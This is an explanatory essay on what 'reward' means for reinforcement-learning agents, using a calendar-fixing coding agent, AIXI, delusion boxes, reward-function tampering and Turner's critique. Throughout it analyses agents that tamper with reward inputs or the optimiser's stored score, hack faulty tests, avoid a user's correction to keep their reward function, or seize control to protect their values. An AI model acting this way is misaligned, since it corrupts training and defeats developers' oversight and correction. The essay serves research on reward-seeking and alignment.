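# What a Reward-Seeking Agent Would Actually Be Seeking

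## From a task outcome to a weight update: where "reward" appears in training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent might play a game, steer a robot or edit software. A scoring procedure assigns its behaviour a number, called the reward, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Researchers long used the method mostly on games and robots. AI companies now also apply it to large language models, once those models have learned to predict text from a very large body of writing.

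Some researchers predict that such training can produce reward-seekers, agents whose choices aim at reward and not only at the task. What those choices aim at is called the agent's target. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a fairly precise definition, in which a reward-seeking model has some representation of whatever grades it and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Other writers take the target to be a number in a computer's memory, a person's approval, or the training update itself. Part of the difficulty is that "reward" has two meanings. In 2026 slides about natural agents, the philosopher de Font Reaulx distinguishes the requirement that reward supply a signal for updating from the requirement that it be something the agent tries to achieve. A training run needs only the updating signal.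 Whether the agent tries to achieve anything called reward is a separate question, and it helps to see first what the word can refer to.

### One coding agent, one training step

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Its policy assigns a probability to each action it might take next in any given situation. A neural network computes these probabilities using its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

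The agent's task is to repair a calendar program in which February always has 28 days. It reads the code, adds a rule that gives February a 29th day in every year divisible by four, runs a few checks of its own and stops. The repair is nearly right, but the Gregorian calendar has no leap day in century years that aren't divisible by 400. February 2100 should therefore have 28 days, but the repaired program gives it 29.

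The actions from reading the request to stopping make up one episode, a stretch of behaviour whose actions share a reward. An episode is often one whole transcript, but it doesn't have to be. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an agent that finishes a piece of work and then checks it for mistakes. If the developers score the checking separately, it is its own episode.

The outcome is the calendar the agent leaves behind, which is correct for almost every year. A developer who says "we reward it for fixing bugs" is using "reward" to refer to this stage.

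The grader then assigns the score. It can be a test suite, a learned model, a language model acting as judge, or a person. This example has two graders. The first is a suite of ten hidden tests, of which the repair passes nine, for a score of 0.9. Real training runs are similar. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight coding model on 1,700 tasks and scored each attempt by the fraction of requested checks it satisfied, so that 3 out of 12 earned 0.25. An attempt that met all 12 requests but broke one existing feature scored zero. The agent saw the written request but not the tests for the new behaviour, and the checks ran only after the attempt ended.

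The other grader is a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an output. It gives the repair 0.4, a score for passable but clumsy work. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train a reward model on those judgements, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. The 0.4 is therefore a prediction of human approval, made without anyone looking at the calendar. Learned graders for code can also predict whether an attempt succeeds. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses as a baseline a model that reads a finished attempt and estimates, without running the code, whether it resolves the task.

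At this stage "reward" can mean the verdict, either the grader's own or that of the people whose ratings the grader imitates.

The training program then adds the scores, 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Other training setups combine scores differently. The training library behind Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* uses a weighted sum, with weights set by the developer. Xiaomi's report on its own models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes multiplying a pass-or-fail test result by two quality scores for some coding tasks, so code that fails the tests scores zero regardless of its quality. Multiplying the calendar repair's scores would give 0.36.

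The reward function is the rule for turning an attempt into a number (run the tests, query the reward model, add the results). The reward signal is the number it produces for one attempt, here 1.3. In many formal models of reinforcement learning, the agent observes this signal after each action. The coding agent does not observe it, because its episode ends before the number is computed.

The training program writes 1.3 to a log, where engineers track the daily average, and passes a copy to the optimiser, the algorithm that changes the weights. The two copies usually agree, but they can differ by design. In Xiaomi's training, a grading agent compares several attempts, and if it confirms that one relied on a leaked answer, the program sets that attempt's "effective" reward to zero before computing anything further. Another rule deducts points from successful attempts that ran too long, which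 yields an "adjusted" reward. An attempt's "reward" can therefore mean more than one number. Redwood Research also distinguishes the logged reward from the reward that the optimiser uses, and imagines an agent that would overwrite the optimiser's copy while the log still showed a failure.

Even the optimiser's copy does not act on the weights as it stands. Training programs commonly have the agent attempt the same task several times (Mehta and colleagues used eight attempts, Xiaomi sixteen) and compare the results. Suppose there are four attempts at the calendar:

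| Attempt | Hidden tests | Reward model | Total | Total minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap day every fourth year | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| Fully correct rule, ugly code | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Leap days from a short fixed list | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Crashes on some years | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Subtracting the average of 1.0 leaves 0.3 for the repair we have been following. Researchers call this difference the advantage. By default, Hugging Face's library also divides it by the spread of the scores, which would turn 0.3 into about 1.3 here, but this example omits that step.

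The optimiser now changes the weights. In its plainest form the change is

change in weights = η × 0.3 × ∇ log π(attempt | task)

where π(attempt | task) is the probability that the policy gives to this attempt at this task, ∇ log π is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise that probability fastest, and η is a small constant that sets the step size. A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. This change in probability is reinforcement. Practical versions cap the size of the step, and where rewards arrive at several points in an episode, the discounted sum of those that follow an action (its return) takes the place of the single total.

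At this last stage, an attempt can earn reward without being reinforced. The attempt that crashes earned a positive reward, 0.7, yet training makes it rarer. If all four attempts had totalled 1.3, each would have had an advantage of zero and the weights would not have changed. Such ties are common on hard tasks. Mehta and colleagues calculate that if an attempt has a one in ten chance of passing and scoring is pass or fail, 43% of groups of eight attempts provide no training signal, nearly always because every attempt fails. Pass-or-fail scoring also gives the same advantage to two attempts that pass the same tests, however much their quality differs. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) aims to address this problem.

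Worse for the developers, the only fully correct calendar in the table receives a third of the push that the flawed one receives, because the reward model scored its style low. When one number covers a whole attempt, as in Xiaomi's basic method, it applies to every piece of text the model produced. The update for the flawed attempt therefore makes the mistake about 2100 more likely, along with good habits such as reading the code first and running checks.

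### What the update leaves open

In this sequence, the developers chose a reward function and the optimiser made some behaviour more likely, but nobody wrote a goal into the network. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, thinks reinforcement learning is better compared to breeding dogs than to training one with biscuits. A breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest, and eventually owns dogs that sit on command, though no dog ever ate a biscuit. On this view, reward selects among policies and is never an incentive that the policy receives.

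That is right as a description of the calendar example, but Ringer also concludes that whatever goal a model learns will obviously not be "get more reward", since the model never sees the reward. This goes too far, because an agent can aim at something it never receives if it has some idea of it, and a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about graders and test suites before reinforcement learning begins. Højmark and colleagues report that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will accept, without special prompting. Such reasoning doesn't prove that the grader's verdict is the target, since a model may write one thing and act on another, but it does show that a model can have the idea of that verdict.

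The reward alone does not determine what the agent will pursue. The standard illustration is the game CoinRun, in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same scores in training, so updates based only on scores could not favour one over the other. Reward itself is ambiguous in a similar way. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an idealised agent that has to work out from its rewards what in the world satisfied its designers. No observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was what satisfied them.

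"It was trained on reward" therefore leaves the target open, and for someone who thinks the target is reward there are at least these candidates:

- **The signal in the agent's input:** a number that reaches the agent as one of its observations.
- **The stored number:** the 1.3 in the log, or the copy that the optimiser uses.
- **The grader's verdict:** the score that the tests, the reward model or a judge assigns.
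- **The intended outcome:** the thing the reward was meant to track, here a calendar that works.
- **Human approval:** what people think of the code, which the reward model tries to predict.
- **Reinforcement and selection:** the push on the weights, or the survival of the agent's own tendencies into the model that the company deploys.

An agent that pursues only the intended outcome is just doing its job, and few people would call it a reward-seeker. The intended outcome is on the list because many people mean it when they say "what we reward", and because every other candidate has to be distinguished from it. Most candidates also have narrower and wider versions, depending on whether the agent cares about only the current episode or about later ones too.

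An agent may want any target on this list terminally, for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. One coding agent might want only a high score. Another might want to keep its present weights, and seek high scores because it believes low scores lead to larger changes in them. The two would behave alike on an ordinary task, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. They distinguish reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. A model that habitually marks difficult tests "skip" is hacking, even if nothing in it represents a grader. A reward-seeker may never hack if it expects the grader to reward honest work.

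### Two agents and a faulty test

Test suites contain errors. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites one study in which larger test suites exposed wrong programs that the original suites had passed, and another that documented incorrect repairs that the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, had accepted. Xiaomi's engineers had an auditing agent read four attempts at each coding task and look for wrong code that passed and correct code that failed.

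Suppose two agents have fully learned the calendar lesson in training, but one aims to write software that works and the other aims to pass the test suite. Every test suite in training was sound, so code passed exactly when it worked, and the two agents wrote the same repairs and earned the same scores. The developers then give both agents a new repository with the same February bug and ask them to follow the Gregorian calendar. The agents can open the repository's test file, where one test wrongly expects February 2100 to have 29 days because its author forgot about century years.

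The agent that aims at working software returns 28 and fails that test, perhaps leaving a note that the test is wrong, while the agent that aims at a pass returns 29. If the developers keep training with this suite, the update will favour 29. They could not have predicted either answer from the earlier scores, which were the same for both agents.

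## The signal in the agent's input: how formal models define reward

The coding agent that repaired the calendar never received its 1.3. Much of the older argument that capable agents will seek reward is about a different kind of agent, one that exists only as a formula. The designer writes down what such an agent seeks, and the formula also fixes what "reward" refers to. It can be a fact about the world, a number that arrives with the agent's observations, or a score that the agent works out from its own picture of the world. The choice makes little difference to behaviour on ordinary tasks, but it matters a great deal once the agent can interfere with its own senses.

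### Three places to write the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a running example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. At every time step, the agent earns a point for each diamond in the goal area and loses a point for each rock there.

The textbook model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and action, and a reward function, R(s) or R(s,a). The agent picks actions that maximise the expected sum of R. Here s is the true state of the grid, so a diamond has to be in the goal area for the point to count, and taping a picture of a diamond to the camera earns nothing. The model cannot represent that kind of cheating. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov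 decision process also doesn't show whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, because it doesn't identify any part of the world as "the reward function". People who use the model assume that the designer can give every state a number such that the highest total goes with a finished task.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal general-purpose agent, dates from 2000 and puts the reward somewhere else. Agent and environment take turns. The agent sends an action a, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation o and a reward r. At step k, planning as far ahead as step m, AIXI chooses

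aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The last sum is over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right, as *intuitive explanation of aixi* does. Each q is a computer program, a candidate for the entire world outside the agent, and U is a universal computer that runs it. A program counts only if it prints exactly the observations and rewards the agent has already received and those it is imagining, when given the agent's actions. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves its weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now to the horizon. Each Σ before the bracket averages over percepts that might come, each max represents the agent choosing its best action at a later step, and the arg max returns the action to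 take now.

Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and one step remains. The shorter program has four times the weight. If it prints a reward of 1 after action A and 0 after action B, and the longer program does the reverse, A has an expected reward of 0.8 and B has 0.2, so AIXI chooses A. AIXI cannot be computed exactly, but it is optimal in a specific sense. *From AGI to ASI (2026)* restates that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

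The formula contains r but not what r is supposed to represent. The programs may well describe the engineers, the diamonds and the cable that carries the reward, but these matter to AIXI only as causes of the next r. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that such an agent "can only optimize over the input it receives" and would take over its input channel if it could. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar, earlier argument.

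The remaining option is to treat percepts as evidence and define the agent's utility over something else. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) begins by arguing that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is expected reward, which isn't a human goal. Dewey also discussed agents that, instead of receiving a reward number, apply their own utility function to the whole history of actions and observations. Mennen thinks this helps only a little, because the function still takes in only what the agent can see. It could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalty. He moves the sum of rewards to the right, inside the sum over programs, and then replaces it with a utility function whose arguments are the program q and the agent's actions. Utility can then depend on what happens in the program, including the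 parts the agent never observes.

This is neat, but it leaves the designer with the awkward job of writing a utility function that can identify the diamonds in an arbitrary program.

### An agent that can rewrite its own input

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what happens when an agent can edit its observations before receiving them. They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the actual world, and a "delusion box" that every observation passes through. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a short program to the box, which runs the program on the inner environment's observation and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The box represents any control a real agent might gain over its sensors or the hardware that delivers its reward.

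They gave the box to four agents, all of which plan roughly as AIXI does but assign utility differently.

The reinforcement-learning agent adds up rewards between 0 and 1, which arrive as part of the observation. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than p, since it yields 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it is worth less than p·r̄ + (1 − p), a bound that assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. An agent that averages 0.5 will switch by the time p passes two thirds, and one that averages 0.9 by about 0.91.

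The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches a goal, but the test for this uses only its observations, so it programs the box to show it the shortest sequence that passes. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it predicts its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce observations that are easy to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It can rule out very few with output it has written for itself and many more by observing the inner environment, so it does not regularly use the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best design for a general AI.

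These results assume that the agent has already explored enough for p to rise high enough for the argument to hold. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" backed by "arguments", and use the word "proof" only where they have one. Still, the reasoning is simple and hard to dispute. The reinforcement-learning agent takes the box because its utility is a component of its observation, and the box gives it control of that component.

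The goal-seeking agent is more instructive about the meaning of "reward" because it takes the box even though it receives no reward. Its designers defined its goal as a condition on observations, so it seeks the appearance of success, though they might have thought that giving it an explicit goal would prevent this.

It is also a little unfair to say that the reinforcement-learning agent deludes itself, because it still receives accurate information about everything except the reward, so it can reason and plan as before. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user but note this difference. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observation itself, so they do lose accurate information about the world.

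In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau make the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their code. An agent with the box can hold its reward at 1 indefinitely, as long as the code that keeps the box set stays intact. In a simple case, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that fixes the box's output at 0. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive, so an observer could not tell which of them had reward as its target.

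### Utility computed over a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) thought that people already show how to avoid the delusion box. His example was his dogs, who were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, judged them reasonably happy, and cared that they were. His judgement came from a mental model built from earlier observations, not from anything he observed at that moment.

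His agent therefore works in two steps. It finds the single program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, weighing fit against length. The program has internal states, and the agent computes

u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

where z is a possible history of those internal states. In words, it averages the utility of what might really have been going on, with probabilities from its own model.

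He works this through for a toy world with three hidden true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance of a break at each step. The agent also has switches that let it set its own observations, which amounts to a delusion box. It leaves them alone because using them would not change the hidden variable and would cut the agent off from the evidence it uses to guess that variable. After 69 steps without that evidence, the chance that the pattern has run unbroken falls to one half, and the agent's guesses drift towards chance.

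Hibbard acknowledges the limits of his argument, which he supports with examples but no general proof. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned the right model no longer needs observations, so the argument gives it no reason to keep making them. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned any model, in terms such as "John Smith is healthy", and hope that the learned model contains something that matches. The method fails for arbitrary environments, though he expects it to work for machines that people build to act in the physical world. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he responds to the worry that the agent's model might be wrong by comparing the agent to someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, and who therefore has more urgent problems than wireheading.

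Hutter has since moved AIXI in this direction. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) lets the agent maximise any continuous utility function of its interaction history, so percepts no longer need to contain a reward. The change is partly motivated by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that an AIXI-like reward maximiser would tend to seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough stretch of history nearly fixes the utility. Without it there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

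Wyeth and Hutter say that their class includes the earlier proposals of Mennen and Hibbard. That seems right, since Hibbard's u(h) is formally a function of the history that infers a model as part of its computation. But the class also contains AIXI's sum of received rewards, so its generality offers no protection against the delusion box. Whether an agent takes the box depends on which member of the class its designer picks.

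Their paper also identifies a gap in the original definition. Some of AIXI's candidate programs stop printing after a while, and no algorithm can rule them all out in advance. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than one, and the designer has to decide what value to give the missing probability. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, while always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if the end of the interaction counts as death, with no further reward.

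Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance and assume the worst possible continuation. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at each step. The same arithmetic then gives action 2 a value of 4/3, and the agent should prefer it. The environment and the rewards are the same in both calculations, but changing the designer's convention for a reward that never comes reverses the agent's choice.

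### Tampering with the function, tampering with its input

Ring and Orseau's box sits between the world and the agent. In practice, the reward usually comes from a program that someone installs and may later update, and the agent might interfere with the program, its input data, or the person who updates it. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which of these kinds of interference would benefit the agent.

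In such a diagram, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises, circles are everything else, and solid arrows run from cause to effect. The agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a chain of arrows from one of its decisions to a diamond. Even then, the incentive is not certain, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the same test to people who rate an AI system's output. A rater has to look at the behaviour before judging it, so the rater's preferences lie on the chain.

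To model reward function tampering, let Θₜ be the settings of the reward function running at time t. The agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state. The designers want the agent to influence its reward by changing the state, but its actions can also influence the reward by changing the settings.

One version of the grid has this problem. Two special tiles hold the value of a rock and the value of a diamond, and each toggles between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. The installed function wrongly values rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1, and the user corrects both if the agent walks past the user. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. A standard reinforcement-learning agent avoids the correction, flips the diamond tile so that both values are +1, and pushes everything into the goal area for three points a step, even though the user wanted only the diamond there.

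The remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on self-modifying agents, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF optimisation (RF for reward function). At step k, the agent scores every future it imagines with its current reward function, so it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Under the current settings, two rocks and a diamond are worth 2 − 1 = 1 point a step, while the rocks alone are worth 2, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the tile.

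Changing this single subscript gives the agent a different kind of target. The standard agent predicts the rewards it will receive and tries to make them large, while the current-RF agent predicts states of the world and ranks them by today's reward function. If someone changes the reward function tomorrow, the current-RF agent may receive a low reward even though its plan was not a mistake. It might be fair to say that this agent does not seek reward at all.

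The agent's reward function may change later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its current reward function, so in the grid it avoids the user and collects rocks indefinitely. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no such reason, so it lets the user correct it on the way and ends up collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that treat the intended reward function as unknown and use the user's corrections as evidence about it. These agents go straight to the user.

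Both results for current-RF agents depend on assumptions, including that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, others can read the reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate.

Input tampering is a separate problem, which Everitt and colleagues equate with Ring and Orseau's box. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in that view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain tile. It gets the highest reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Scoring possible futures with the current reward function does not help, because that function already rewards a fake diamond as much as a real one.

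One solution, based on Hibbard's idea, is to have the reward function read the agent's beliefs about the state instead of the camera image. An agent that put the fakes in place itself should know that they are fake. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the beliefs keep track of the task. Sharing a camera between the agent and the reward function gives some protection, because an agent that fakes the image also loses information. With separate cameras, the agent can fake the reward function's image without losing information.

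Everitt and Hutter's earlier *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* proposes a compromise. The agent still receives the reward signal in its percept, but uses it to learn about a utility function instead of maximising it directly. A constraint on the agent's actions, which the designer states in terms of the agent's beliefs, removes the incentive to fake the signal.

### Four things people call wireheading

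The word "wireheading" comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a lever to stimulate it and neglected to eat. In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Gao distinguishes four meanings of the word. The table lists his names for them alongside those of Everitt and colleagues.

| What the agent does | Gao | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
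| Scores highly in a way the designers did not intend, with the reward process intact | Specification gaming, or reward hacking | Gaming, which is not tampering |
| Feeds the reward function false inputs, as with the fake diamonds | Reward function input tampering | RF-input tampering |
| Changes the reward function, as with the tiles | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering |
| Sets the number that goes into the learning algorithm | Wireheading | Reward function tampering, since it covers the function's output |

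*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models? (2025)* defines wireheading differently, as any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, which includes everything below the table's first row.

The delusion box does not fit neatly into one row. The goal-seeking agent uses it to feed fake observations to its own test, so it is tampering with an input. The reinforcement-learning agent has no such test. It receives a reward that has already been computed and uses the box to overwrite that number, which is closer to wireheading proper on Gao's list. Both agents use the same box in the same way, so the classification depends on where the modeller has drawn the boundary of the reward function.

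Gao notes that which of these problems can occur depends on the formal model. Specification gaming can happen in any model. Input tampering requires a reward function that cannot observe the full state. Changing the reward function or the signal itself requires an "embedded" agent, one that is part of the world it acts on. The usual formalism of reinforcement learning places the agent outside that world, so it cannot express the question of whether the agent will seize its reward signal. In the Markov decision process of the original grid, for example, only gaming is possible.

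### How far the formulas carry over

There is a strong case that a reward-seeker seeks the signal in its input, starting with how the field has defined its subject. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" of 2004 holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of "a received scalar signal". The agent's only contact with what its designers intended is through what it receives, so it cannot learn anything from an intended reward that never appears in its percepts.

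Using a signal also means the designer doesn't have to describe the goal in terms of a world model that doesn't exist yet. Hibbard admits that a model-based utility function is impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment, and that an observed reward is one answer to this problem. He replies that a signal that can accurately guide an agent already contains a good deal of knowledge about the environment. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make a model-based utility function any easier to build. Finally, defining reward as a signal gives the definite prediction that an agent will take control of its input if offered it.

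That prediction, however, comes from the arg max in AIXI's formula. AIXI pursues r because it is defined as maximising r. Wyeth and Hutter replace r with another quantity and get an equally good agent with a different target. The calendar agent's weights contain no such arg max, and the researcher Alex Turner has raised this objection to the idea that trained agents optimise reward.

Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal, so their agents pursue reward by definition. They say they are concerned only with whether the training objective is the right one ("outer alignment"), not with what a trained model ends up pursuing. Gao similarly notes in a footnote that the reward function is not necessarily the policy's final goal.

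A trained agent might still take the delusion box. In the comments on Gao's post, one reader argues that an AI that judges plans by its current values would reject every form of wireheading, since breaking the camera does nothing to clean up the rubbish. Another replies that this depends on the values. If an agent's value function started from a language model such as GPT-3, he would bet that it would give a high score to a plan like typing a command in order to feel amazingly good.

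## The stored number

Training might leave a coding agent wanting the number that trained it, even though nobody writes a reward-maximising formula into the agent. In this most literal kind of reward-seeking, the agent wants a number stored somewhere in the company's computers to be high. Meinke, an AI safety researcher, suggests that a model might think about reward in terms of what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or what number is stored in a particular memory location. A model that thinks about the memory location also has to settle which location it means, because a training run can hold several copies of the score.

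### Which copy training reinforces

A score can first appear in the agent's context, the text it can read while it works. The calendar agent never sees its final reward, but it runs its own checks with a program that prints how many passed. The other two copies, in the log and the optimiser, appear only after the episode.

Suppose the worst of the four calendar attempts, the one that crashes on some years, changes one of these numbers to 10. Its real total was 0.7 and the group's average was 1.0, so its advantage was −0.3. If it rigs the printout of its own checks, the hidden tests still run as usual, the optimiser still receives 0.7, and the update makes the whole attempt less likely, including the step that did the rigging. If it edits the log, the engineers see a spike on a chart, but the weights change as they would have anyway.

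Overwriting the optimiser's copy, by contrast, raises the group's average to 3.325 and gives the crashing attempt an advantage of about +6.7. The other three attempts fall below average, and the advantage of the only fully correct calendar drops from +0.1 to −2.2. Training would therefore push the model towards tampering and away from every honest repair, though practical optimisers cap the size of the step. If the model learned to write in a 10 on all four attempts, they would tie, every advantage would be zero, and training would not push it back towards fixing calendars.

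*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this argument about a very similar agent, whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. In the paper's model, a motivation gains or loses influence depending on the actions it leads to. Wanting a high number in the log can gain influence as long as the agent can't edit the log, because the agent's best option is then to pass more tests, which raises both the logged number and the optimiser's copy. The motivation stops gaining influence once the agent can edit the log and spends its effort on that instead.

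An attempt might also edit the log and repair the calendar well, and because the update covers everything the agent did, it would reinforce the edit along with the repair. But the edit contributed nothing to the score, so over many attempts it should appear in low-scoring attempts about as often as in high-scoring ones. An edit that raises the optimiser's copy is reinforced for its own effect. If training does produce an agent that wants a stored number and can reach all the copies, training favours wanting only the optimiser's copy.

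### The textbook and the well-read model

The most obvious argument for this reading is that reinforcement learning appears to be defined this way. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook defines the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In its first chapter, *Introduction*, the environment sends the agent "a single number called the reward" at each step, and the agent's "sole objective" is to maximise the total over the long run. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives examples of robots learning to walk, escape from mazes and collect empty cans, and concludes that "The agent always learns to maximize its reward."

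Sutton and Barto are more careful than these quotations suggest. They warn that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods for solving it and a field of study, and they say many confusions come from mixing up the problem with the methods. The reward signal defines the goal of the problem. A genetic algorithm can solve such a problem by running many fixed policies, keeping those that collected the most reward and trying random variations on them. The winner could be a simple table of responses that contains nothing about reward. It would still be a good solution, so we can use the definition to score an agent without knowing what the agent is seeking.

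The definition is also of little use for understanding tampering. Sutton and Barto let the agent know exactly how its rewards are computed, but they always place the computation outside the agent, because it defines the task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". An agent that can overwrite the optimiser's copy of the reward breaks this condition, and the textbook's formalism was not meant to predict what such an agent would do.

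A better argument starts from the fact that language models have already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select that policy. He thinks training would teach the agent to care about the task rather than reward only if the reward function matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he calls "an extremely strong condition".

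The calendar example does not meet it. The reward model scored tidy code with a mistake higher than ugly code without one. An agent that anticipated this would have outscored an agent that cared only about leap years.

This is a strong argument for some kind of reward-seeking, but a weaker one for seeking the stored number in particular. An agent can predict which code the reward model will score highly without thinking about memory locations. Seeking the number has an advantage over seeking the grader's verdict only when the agent can change one without the other, which it rarely can in a competently run training system. An agent could still come to care about the number in training and act on this later, when it does get the chance. But the texts it learned from don't make the number a likelier goal than the other candidates, because they use the word "reward" for all of them.

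### Turner's objection

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known case against the literal reading. He defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices, as an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, it would rather receive the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without receiving the reward. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it, which helps because researchers can observe choices much more easily than representations.

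Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that "intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". He argues that an update strengthens the thoughts that led to reward. When you go out for pizza with friends and the taste releases reward in your brain, your brain mostly strengthens thoughts about your friends, the way to the shop and where your wallet was. If you had instead been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward would have strengthened that thought, and you would have become a little more like someone who eats for the sake of reward. So someone can come to seek reward this way, but it happens most easily to a person who already thinks about reward.

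Turner then replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. In his example, a person presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, such as a rule for recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner asks why it would want to press the button itself, since doing so would only make it press the button more often in future, and its past training gave it habits and values to do with rubbish. He adds that it would have a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that rewired itself to care about the button would stop putting rubbish away.

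His collaborator Quintin Pope notes that the robot might still take control of the button to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values. It would then be seeking power to protect its concern for tidying, though an observer could easily think it wanted reward.

The essay also responds to two standard reasons for expecting reward optimisers. One is that theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that if the theorems applied to you, your brain would force you to cross the world to take cocaine as long as cocaine was rewarding enough. The theorems assume exhaustive exploration, which real agents don't do, and an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

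The other reason is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, much as CoinRun illustrated.

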